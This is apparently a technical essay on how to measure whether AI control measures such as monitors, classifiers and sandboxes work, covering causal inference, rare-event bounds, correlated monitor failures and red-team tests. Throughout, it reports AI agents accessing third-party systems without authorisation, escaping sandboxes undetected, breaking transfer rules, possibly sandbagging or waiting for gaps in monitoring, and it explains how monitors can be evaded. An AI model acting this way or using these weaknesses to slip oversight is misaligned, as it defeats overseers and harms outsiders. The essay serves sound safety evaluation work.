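# Evaluating whether AI control measures work without running the unsafe counterfactual

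## What it means for a control measure to work, and why the comparison cannot be run

AI control measures are safeguards that developers put around an AI system to stop or limit harmful actions, whatever the system tries to do. The common ones are monitors (usually other AI models that read what the system did and flag anything suspicious), classifiers that block an action before it runs, limits on the files and networks the system can reach, and human review. Developers need them because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

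How well the measures work is much less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the limited evidence on safeguards in real-world use as a key challenge for policymakers, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

If a lab has monitored its AI agents for a year and seen no catastrophe, the monitor may have stopped one, or the model may never have tried anything catastrophic. The lab may also have been lucky, because catastrophes are rare enough that a year can easily pass without one. The clean record is consistent with all three explanations, so it isn't enough to show which is correct. Something may also have gone wrong without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to third parties'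 real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

Running a monitor for longer does not help much if nobody measures how well it works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer's safety framework for this. The developer reviews its agents' actions "for evidence of harm", which may turn up incidents but gives no ongoing estimate of how well the safeguards work.

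### The effect of a measure is a difference

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the definition of an effect that this problem needs. Take a unit $u$, which can be a patient, a school pupil or, here, one lab over one year. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome if the unit gets the treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome for the same unit if it gets the alternative $c$ instead. The effect of the treatment is

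$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

For a control measure, $t$ is the lab with the measure, $c$ is the same lab over the same period without it, and $Y$ is the amount of harm. If the measure works, $Y$ under $t$ minus $Y$ under $c$ is negative.

Each unit gets either $t$ or $c$, so nobody observes both outcomes. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new surgery she would have died after one year, but her doctors never learn this. Similarly, a lab with its monitor on can't observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same system over the same period without the monitor.

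Holland saw two ways around the problem, and both require an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. One is to assume that the unit stays the same between tries. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on believes that the switch did it, because the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That belief is reasonable unless the lamp was already flickering. The other is to compare averages across many units, some with the treatment and some without, instead of looking for the effect on a single unit. An AI agent is in one respect an easier subject than Joyce, since a developer can restart it from the same state and try again, but this is safe only where the agent cannot reach anything real.

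Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The answer to "Does the monitor work?" may well depend on whether the alternative is no protection at all or access limits plus human review.

### A lab with six divisions

A hypothetical lab has six divisions, each running 10,000 agent sessions a week. A session is one agent working on one task from start to finish. The lab therefore runs 60,000 sessions a week, or about 3.1 million a year.

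In 2 of every 1,000 sessions, the agent does something mildly out of bounds, such as opening a file it has no permission to read. This is a precursor event, a frequent, mild failure that researchers think shares causes with the rare, severe one. The lab sees about 20 of these events a week in each division and 120 overall. If we also assume, purely for illustration, that catastrophes would occur at a rate of 1 per million sessions without the control measure, the whole lab would expect about three a year. Nobody knows the true rate for any real lab.

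Precursor events are 2,000 times as common as the catastrophes, so a study can count enough of them within weeks. But using them as a proxy assumes that the two share a cause. An agent that opens a forbidden file because it is rushing to finish its task may have little in common with one that plans sabotage, and a fix for the rushing could leave the sabotage untouched. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes a related argument. As thezvi roughly paraphrases it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model would have to think about serious harm so often to succeed at it even once that somebody would catch it at least once. Thezvi is sceptical, partly because the dangerous misbehaviour might look no different from the kinds the lab already detects and tolerates. If so, a falling count of precursor events is much weaker evidence than it seems that catastrophes have become less likely.

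### Attempts, misses and harm

Risk per session splits into three factors:

$$\text{risk} = a \times m \times h$$

- $a$ is the attempt rate, the share of sessions in which the system tries a harmful action.
- $m$ is the miss rate, the share of those attempts that the control measure lets pass. (The catch rate is $1 - m$.)
- $h$ is the average harm done by an attempt that gets through.

Anthropic's risk report similarly splits risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. thezvi calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the pieces. The same is true of the split used here, but it still helps readers identify which piece a given study has measured.

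A blocking classifier mostly lowers $m$. Access limits can lower $h$, because an agent with few permissions can do less damage. A reviewer who steps in quickly after a miss can also lower $h$. A measure can lower $a$ by deterrence, if the model knows someone is watching and holds back. The nearest support for deterrence comes from work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear benign in tests and act differently once deployed. A model that can spot a test might also spot a monitor, but this is an inference from the warning, which includes no estimate of the size of the effect.

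Suppose that in the six-division lab every attempt would become a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The lab then adds a measure that misses 10% of attempts, deters enough attempts to halve their rate, and halves the harm from those that get through. Risk falls to $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 2.5% of what it was. A red-team test, in which people or models play the attacker, would measure only the 10% miss rate, because the attackers attack every time by design.

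Deterrence can also make the red-team figure too low. If the watched model makes half as many attempts but takes more care over each, and the miss rate rises to 40%, the first two factors (0.5 and 0.4) multiply to 20%, twice what the red-team figure alone would suggest. Combining a miss rate from one setting with an attempt rate from another can therefore give the wrong result.

A similar error can occur in estimating the harm factor, $h$, which concerns only the attempts that the monitor misses. Suppose that 90 of 100 attempts are clumsy, with a harm of 1 each, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other 10 are careful, with a harm of 10 each, and the monitor misses 60% of them. Expected harm is about 61. An analyst who multiplies the 100 attempts by the overall miss rate (6.9%) and the average harm of all attempts (1.9) gets about 13, because that average includes attempts the monitor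 caught.

Even the miss rate combines several separate rates. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* looks at how OpenAI and Anthropic check monitors that read transcripts after the fact. Both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flag, and it does not publish how many of the transcripts reach a human reviewer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates three claims: that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they are themselves trustworthy. To use invented figures, if monitors cover 90% of sessions and flag 95% of the attacks in them, and the filters pass on 90% of those flags, then reviewers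 see 77% of attacks. The miss rate is therefore 23%, but the figure most likely to appear in a summary is 5%, the share of attacks that monitors fail to flag in the sessions they cover.

Developers can also be unclear about how much of a control system they tested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic amended it to clarify that the red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

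### Why the lab cannot just switch the measure off

The obvious experiment is to remove the control measure and count the catastrophes. In the imaginary lab, the expected number over a year is about three if all six divisions go without the measure, and about one and a half if only three do. The lab would learn much only as catastrophes happened. If none did, it would know little more than before, because the absence of a rare event is weak evidence.

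Medical trials also expose people to risk, but the patients consent, and doctors can halt the trial at the first bad signs. Running an AI without control measures to see what happens would lack both safeguards. Most of the people a catastrophic failure would hurt are outside the lab and have not agreed to the risk, and stopping the experiment afterwards would not undo the harm. Anthropic's four incidents are a mild version of the same problem, because the third parties whose systems Claude entered had not volunteered for a cybersecurity test.

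Models do run without protection anyway. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) quotes two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gaps like these carry the same danger as the forbidden experiment but are less informative, because nobody set up a comparison group or decided beforehand what to count.

One milder comparison that may be acceptable is to add a new layer while all the old ones stay on, and see what changes. This raises few ethical problems, but it measures only what the new layer adds to the old ones, not how well the old ones work. If the existing monitor and the new one each miss 10% of attempts, the pair might miss 1% if their blind spots are unrelated, or still 10% if their blind spots are the same.

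The other option is to remove protection inside a sealed test environment, where a successful attack hits only dummy targets. The risk is that the environment fails to contain the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes OpenAI's disclosure that its models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic responded with a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The sandbox is therefore a control measure too, and evaluators have to find out whether it works before relying on it to test other measures.

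### Confounding and validity

An evaluation that leaves the control measure in place has to take its comparison case, the one without the measure, from somewhere else, such as another division, an earlier month or a simulation. The comparison is confounded if the two cases also differ in some other way that affects the outcome. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016), written for people who evaluate economic policy, gives the example of a loan programme for firms. The programme looks better than it is if the more ambitious firms apply, because they would have grown anyway, and worse than it is if firms in trouble apply.

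Both can happen in the six-division lab. Suppose the division with the most careful managers adopts the monitor first. Its agents already had tighter instructions and fewer precursor events, so the monitor would look more effective than it is. Or suppose the lab puts the monitor first on the division that worries it most. The monitored agents would then look worse than the rest. Comparing the same division before and after is also unreliable, because labs rarely change one thing at a time. While its evaluations were on hold, Anthropic introduced the new classifier, ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations, and turned to hardening the sandbox. If escapes then fell, a before-and-after count would not show how much of the fall was due to the classifier.

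Internal validity is how well a study rules out such rival explanations for the difference it found. External validity is how well the finding carries over to other settings, which for control measures mostly means from tests to real deployment. A study often has one without the other. If a lab flips a coin before each sandbox session to decide whether the monitor is on, the study has excellent internal validity because only chance determines which sessions are monitored. But the agent may recognise the sandbox and behave differently there than at work, in which case the lab learns little about the six divisions, however precise the result. Counts from live operation have strong external validity because they cover the relevant agents doing their real work, but weak internal validity because every confounder is still present.

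### What can stand in for the comparison

Each available substitute has a drawback. A record with no catastrophes can give an upper bound on how often they happen, but only with the measure on. Red-team tests estimate the miss rate against attackers who are trying hard, and planted cases, which are fake attacks slipped into live traffic, estimate it under working conditions. In a stepped-wedge rollout, every division eventually gets the measure and a lottery decides the order, which deals with the careful-managers problem. Where only one division or lab has the measure, a synthetic control estimates what would have happened there without it, using a weighted average of others that lack it. Natural experiments use an outage or outside rule that left some sessions unprotected. Incident reviews and replays assess whether a given measure would have stopped a past failure. Criminologists have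 long had to judge evidence of such uneven quality, and have built rating schemes for it, such as the Maryland Scale. A developer with a model waiting for release has to go further and combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

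## What a record without catastrophes can show

A lab gets a clean record without extra effort, since it builds up while the agents do their ordinary work. The record puts an upper bound on how often catastrophes happen while the control measure is on. Showing that the measure is the reason for the clean record is much harder, and would take decades of ordinary traffic.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every session has the same small probability $p$ of ending in a catastrophe, and that sessions do not affect each other. The probability of getting through $n$ sessions without a catastrophe is then

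$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The usual upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a record without catastrophes would occur only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-np} = 0.05$ gives $np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so the bound is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The six-division lab runs 60,000 sessions a week, so it needs 3 million clean sessions, or 50 weeks, to bound the rate below 1 per million. Getting below 1 per 10 million takes nearly ten years. At steady traffic, $T$ clean years rule out (with 95% confidence) any rate above three catastrophes per $T$ years. One clean year therefore can't rule out an average of two catastrophes a year, because a lab with that average still has a 14% chance of a year with none. Supporting a claim of at most one catastrophe a century would take 300 clean years.

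All of this describes the lab with its monitor on. To credit the monitor, we also need to know how often catastrophes would happen without it. If the rate is 1 per million sessions, as the example assumed, an unmonitored lab would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million sessions without a catastrophe, so a clean year would be decent evidence that something was preventing them. If the rate is 1 per 10 million, the unmonitored lab would have a 74% chance, and the same record would be very little evidence that the monitor works.

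### Counting catastrophes in two groups

A lab could in principle measure both rates by running part of its traffic with the monitor and the rest without it. This experiment is unacceptable, but calculating its size is useful because any study that compares counts of catastrophes needs a similar number of them.

Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the rates per session in the two arms, with $n$ sessions in each. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance equal to their mean, so the difference between the two observed rates has variance $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/n$. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference if that difference is $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors wide. Solving for $n$ gives

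$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}.$$

If the monitor halves the catastrophe rate from 1 to 0.5 per million sessions, the study needs about 47 million sessions in each arm. With half the lab's traffic in each arm, that would take about 30 years, during which the lab should expect about 71 catastrophes. The effect of a monitor that prevents 90% of catastrophes is easier to detect, but the study would still take nearly seven years, with about 12 catastrophes expected.

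Detecting a halving takes about 71 events, whether they are rare, like catastrophes, or common, like opened files. The lab would record 71 precursor events in less than a week.

### What engineers found about very reliable systems

People who certify flight-control software have had the same problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Observing the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

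Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward does not make the testing time practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, because rarer bugs need more testing to find. A lab that patches its monitor after each observed miss should probably expect the same pattern.

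Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that handle few inputs in real life but that testers can run very fast. An AI lab is partly in this position, because it can run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel. But the extra sessions are tests, and the agent may behave differently in them than in real work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They described the prior with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. After a failure-free period $t_0$, the probability of surviving a further period $t$ is

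$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

After $t_0$ sessions without a catastrophe, an observer who started with no relevant knowledge should assign probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to the next $t$ sessions also being clean. After 3 million clean sessions, this observer should give even odds on another 3 million. The observer would need to see a billion clean sessions before giving even odds on a billion more.

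A stronger prior raises the figure, but then most of the figure comes from the prior. With $a=1$ and $b$ equal to 10 million sessions, the observer gives even odds on 10 million clean sessions before the lab has run any. A clean record of 3 million raises that figure to 13 million. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation, and they doubted that the usual sources could supply one. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By that formula, a lab with ten safe releases could claim about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be safe. Combining a good development history with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement.

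Other Bayesian work assumes the worst about what the expert does not know. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert who makes a claim and states a confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the monitored lab will never have a catastrophe, and has no idea what rate to expect if that is wrong. Before the lab has run any sessions, the worst case for the first year is a 1% chance of catastrophe, because catastrophe might be certain if the expert is wrong. After one clean year, the worst case for the next year is about 0.25%. A very high rate would already have caused a catastrophe, and a very low one probably would not cause one next year, so the worst rate is the one that gives a 50% chance of catastrophe each year ($0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$).

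So the clean year does help here, by a factor of four. But the result depends on the 99%, which is hard to justify for a language model that reads another language model's transcripts. For simple programs, a mathematical proof or long experience with nearly identical designs might justify it. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to a more modest policy in the UK nuclear industry, whose guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

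### Extrapolating from smaller samples

A clean session counts for more if someone can measure how close it came to going wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. For each query in a test set, measure the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and look perfectly safe to someone who runs it once.
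2. Convert each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries the developer expects in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst query.

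Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models, with behaviours such as giving out instructions for making dangerous chemicals. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Their forecasts of the worst query were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They always drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users or attackers change what they ask.

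Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a less favourable case. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one test set, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. This can happen when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one session in 100,000 gives an agent an unusual opportunity for sabotage, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly not include one, and a line fitted to the ordinary sessions will not account for it.

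To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model until the forecast fitted it better, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings. They worried that a model could learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for instance by moving the bad behaviour to a later part of the response where the score does not register it. They checked longer responses from one set of retrained models and found no such shift.

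Other methods make the failures more common and then correct for having done so. An early example for language models is Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which estimates the probability that a small model outputs one particular word fragment. One of its methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that triggers the output more often, then gives each result less weight in proportion to how over-represented it is. On average, this was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal states. But Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, which has the same weakness as a clean record. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk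 may be better served by a method that tends to overestimate.

Later work applies importance sampling to whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and reweights the results. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would most likely produce no harmful response. But the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the weights become enormous and the estimate can collapse when the unsafe version rarely fails in one of the ways the original does.

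Other methods don't need the second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one response in ten is bad enough to pass a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six steps reach one in a million, and each step needs only a modest sample. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. However, their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the results as deployment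 rates.

These methods appeal to someone evaluating a control measure because they try to estimate how often the model would do harm if nothing stopped it, which a clean record doesn't show. So far they mostly cover single responses to set prompts, which are very different from an agent sabotaging a project over several hours. Pushing the methods much further may also be unsafe. Schwarzer and Niekum chose extrapolation over importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

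### When the bound fails

The rule of three holds only if the lab notices every catastrophe, the catastrophe rate stays constant, and the sessions are independent. Each of these conditions is doubtful for AI agents.

If reviewers would recognise only half of all catastrophes, the bound doubles to $6/n$. OpenAI researchers made a more careful allowance for missed cases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). After the release of GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would put the bound at about 4 per million. The researchers claimed a looser bound of 29 per million, because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. In the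 six-division lab, a rate of 29 per million would mean about 90 cases a year. Even this bound assumes that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, which is hard to defend for sabotage that a model is trying to hide.

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If the lab replaces its model every ten weeks, no model collects more than 600,000 clean sessions, so the bound for each one never falls below 5 per million, however many years the overall record covers. Pooling the records means assuming that the new model is no worse than the old ones. The rate can also change with how people use a model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Changes to the monitor cause a similar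 problem. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix to a program can make it worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures.

Sessions are not independent when many of them are effectively the same trial. Suppose the lab's sessions come in batches of 100 that use the same instructions on nearly the same task, so that if one session in a batch went wrong, all of them would. Three million sessions then count as only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 per million to 1 per 10,000.

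The worst case is a model that has harmful goals, understands its situation, and waits. Such a model has no reason to attack at a steady rate, and might do nothing until it gets access to something valuable or finds a gap in the monitoring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is waiting for an opportunity that has not yet come. A harmless model and a waiting model both produce a clean record, so the auditor cannot use the record to tell them apart. A longer clean record even raises the 5% slightly, because it makes a third possibility, a model that attacks at random, less likely. To lower the estimate, the auditor would need sessions in which the opportunity exists, or at least appears to, rather than more sessions of the same kind.

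### Why miss rates do not multiply

If no single safeguard can be shown to be reliable enough, the natural response is to stack several and hope that they fail independently, so that their miss rates multiply. Aviation engineers had the same hope for software. Their plan was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, so that the rest would outvote a mistake in one.

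Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent in the 1980s. As Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson produced 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, a typical pair of versions would have failed together on about one input in two million. The versions failed together far more often than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

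Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons for results like this: different programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. The second reason can make programs fail together even when they have nothing in common. Suppose that 80 of every 100 attacks are obvious and both monitors catch all of them. The other 20 are subtle, and each monitor independently has a 50% chance of missing each one. Each monitor then misses 10 attacks in 100 on average. Both miss a quarter of the subtle attacks, so 5 attacks in 100 get past both monitors, five times the 1 in 100 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

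In general, if $m_A(x)$ and $m_B(x)$ are the two monitors' probabilities of missing attack $x$, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their averages over all attacks, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \mathrm{Cov}\big(m_A(x),\, m_B(x)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the monitors tend to miss the same attacks. It can be negative when each tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair then misses fewer attacks than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. This is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguard, such as a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and an access limit that applies regardless of that reasoning.

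Two monitors built on language models are probably less independent than Knight and Leveson's programs. Separate people wrote those programs, whereas two monitors may share much of their training data or even be the same model with different instructions. An attack that gets past one may well get past the other. If the monitored agent also comes from the same model, it might be good at predicting what will get past its monitors.

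Testing cannot establish that extremely rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagined program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours. If they actually failed together once in $10^7$ hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might easily take the absence of joint failures as proof of independence.

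Monitors with miss rates of several percent are much easier to evaluate, because a lab can measure their joint miss rate directly, without assuming anything about independence. The rule of three applies again, with attacks in place of sessions. If a lab tests all the safeguards together against 300 attacks and they stop every one, the joint miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The same result with 30,000 attacks would lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. But the bound covers only attacks like those tested, and 300 variations on one idea provide much less evidence than 300 distinct attacks.

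## Tests in which people or models play the attacker

Ordinary traffic contains very few attacks, so evaluators have to stage their own to see how a control measure handles them. The six-division lab might wait years for a real attempt at sabotage, but a red team can make 300 attempts in a few weeks, and does no harm if what it tries to steal is a dummy. Because the testers are not the real attackers, their results carry over to real attacks only under several assumptions. One is that the attacker behaves in the test as it would when doing real work, which has become especially doubtful for AI models.

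### How a test runs

Suppose the lab wants to know how well its monitor would stop an agent from copying confidential files to an outside server. Its evaluators would go through roughly these steps:

1. Fix the threat: who the attacker is (here, the agent itself) and what it is trying to do.
2. Fix the attacker's access: its tools and permissions, what it knows about the monitor, how many tries it gets, and what happens after a failed one.
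3. Choose a harmless stand-in for the catastrophe. The evaluators might put a worthless file where the confidential one would be, and count a success for the attacker if the file reaches a server that they control.
4. Let the red team attack.
5. Run the monitor over the attacks and over a large batch of ordinary sessions, and report the catch rate at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance.

The ordinary sessions are needed to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flags every session catches every attack. Most monitors give each session a suspicion score, and the lab sends sessions that score above a chosen threshold to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

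A lab can usually tolerate only a very low false-alarm rate. At 60,000 sessions a week, a rate of 1% sends 600 harmless sessions to the reviewers, and a rate of 0.1% sends 60. Suppose the reviewers have time for 60. Monitor A catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 40% at 0.1%, while monitor B catches 85% and 70% at those same rates. The lab should use B, although A looks better in a test at the 5% rate. The area under the ROC curve, a popular one-number summary, has the same problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary session, and it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would send the reviewers more sessions than they could check.

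Even if only 0.1% of sessions are flagged, nearly every flag is false. If the agents attempt one real attack per million sessions, the lab sees one about every 17 weeks, and in that time the reviewers read about 1,000 false alarms. By then they may well approve the real attack without checking it carefully. A two-week test with alert reviewers would not reveal this problem.

### Turning the safeguard off in a sealed environment

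In a sealed environment, evaluators can also run the same tasks without the safeguard, which would not be allowed in deployment. The catch rate gives the share of attempts that the safeguard stopped. Comparing runs with and without the safeguard also shows how many of those attempts would have done harm.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank in which an agent could transfer money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. In one arm the software blocked prohibited transfers, and in the other it recorded them and let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model, attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of scenarios when the software blocked them, but completed one in 41% when the software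 let them through.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a record of completed harms can hide many attempts. But a lab that counted every blocked transfer as a prevented harm would overstate the safeguard's effect, claiming 82 per 100 scenarios when removing the block led to only 41.

The numbers themselves should not carry much weight. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to execution constraints or enforcement by the environment, but the permitted arm was meant to have no enforcement. In their illustrative example, the agent received the same prompt in both arms but opened with two transfers of $1,000 in the permitted arm and a single transfer of $2,000 in the blocked arm. They had set the model to respond deterministically, so its first move should have been identical in both. Something other than the block may have differed between the arms, and a sealed comparison is useful only if nothing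 else differs.

In another arm of the study, where the model had no tools and could only talk, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Evaluators who tested this model only in conversation would have estimated an attempt rate of zero.

### From the measured miss rate to the real one

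If the monitor catches all 300 of the red team's attempts, the rule of three bounds the miss rate at about 1%, but only for attacks like those. To apply that figure to the real threat, the evaluators need four premises:

- The red team is at least as able as the real attacker.
- It has at least as much access.
- It tries at least as hard.
- The test resembles deployment in everything that affects whether the monitor catches an attack.

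If all four hold, the real attacker should do no better than the red team did. Otherwise, the 1% applies only to the red team.

A successful attack proves, without any of these premises, that the safeguard can fail in at least that way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same point about tests of what a model can do. A success sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but a failure does not set an upper bound, because a better method might have succeeded. In their example, from a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of vulnerabilities. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An evaluator who tested a monitor against the first setup would have used a much weaker attacker than the model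 could be.

Barnett and Thiergart think the ability premise can hold in principle for misuse by people, because developers can give testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model, and they doubt that testers can match a determined state in any case. They are more pessimistic about attacks by the model itself. Testers have to elicit the strongest attack the model could make, and the model may be better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them. It might also deliberately underperform.

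Even a test that makes an honest attempt to use a strong attacker goes out of date quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post on monitoring, was published in December 2026. It concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one of the tests, a model tries to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checks its actions but cannot read its reasoning. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The most recent model tested, which AISI identifies only by a codename, managed 32%. A lab that had tested its monitor against those earlier models would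 have reported a rate of undetected escapes at most a third as high as the rate for Mythos 5.2. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. For a lab that wants to know the miss rate, the 45% is more relevant, because a model trying to escape would not refuse. But it may differ from the miss rate, because the attempts it counts may include some that failed because the model wasn't skilful enough. If 30 of every 100 attempts had failed for that reason, the monitor would have missed 45 of the other 70, or 64%.

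An attacker's access includes the number of attempts it gets. An agent that can try 100 times without consequences has a 63% chance of getting past a monitor that misses 1% of attempts. If the lab shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the chance is 1%, because the first attempt has to succeed. Two labs with the same monitor and the same red-team result can therefore face very different risks.

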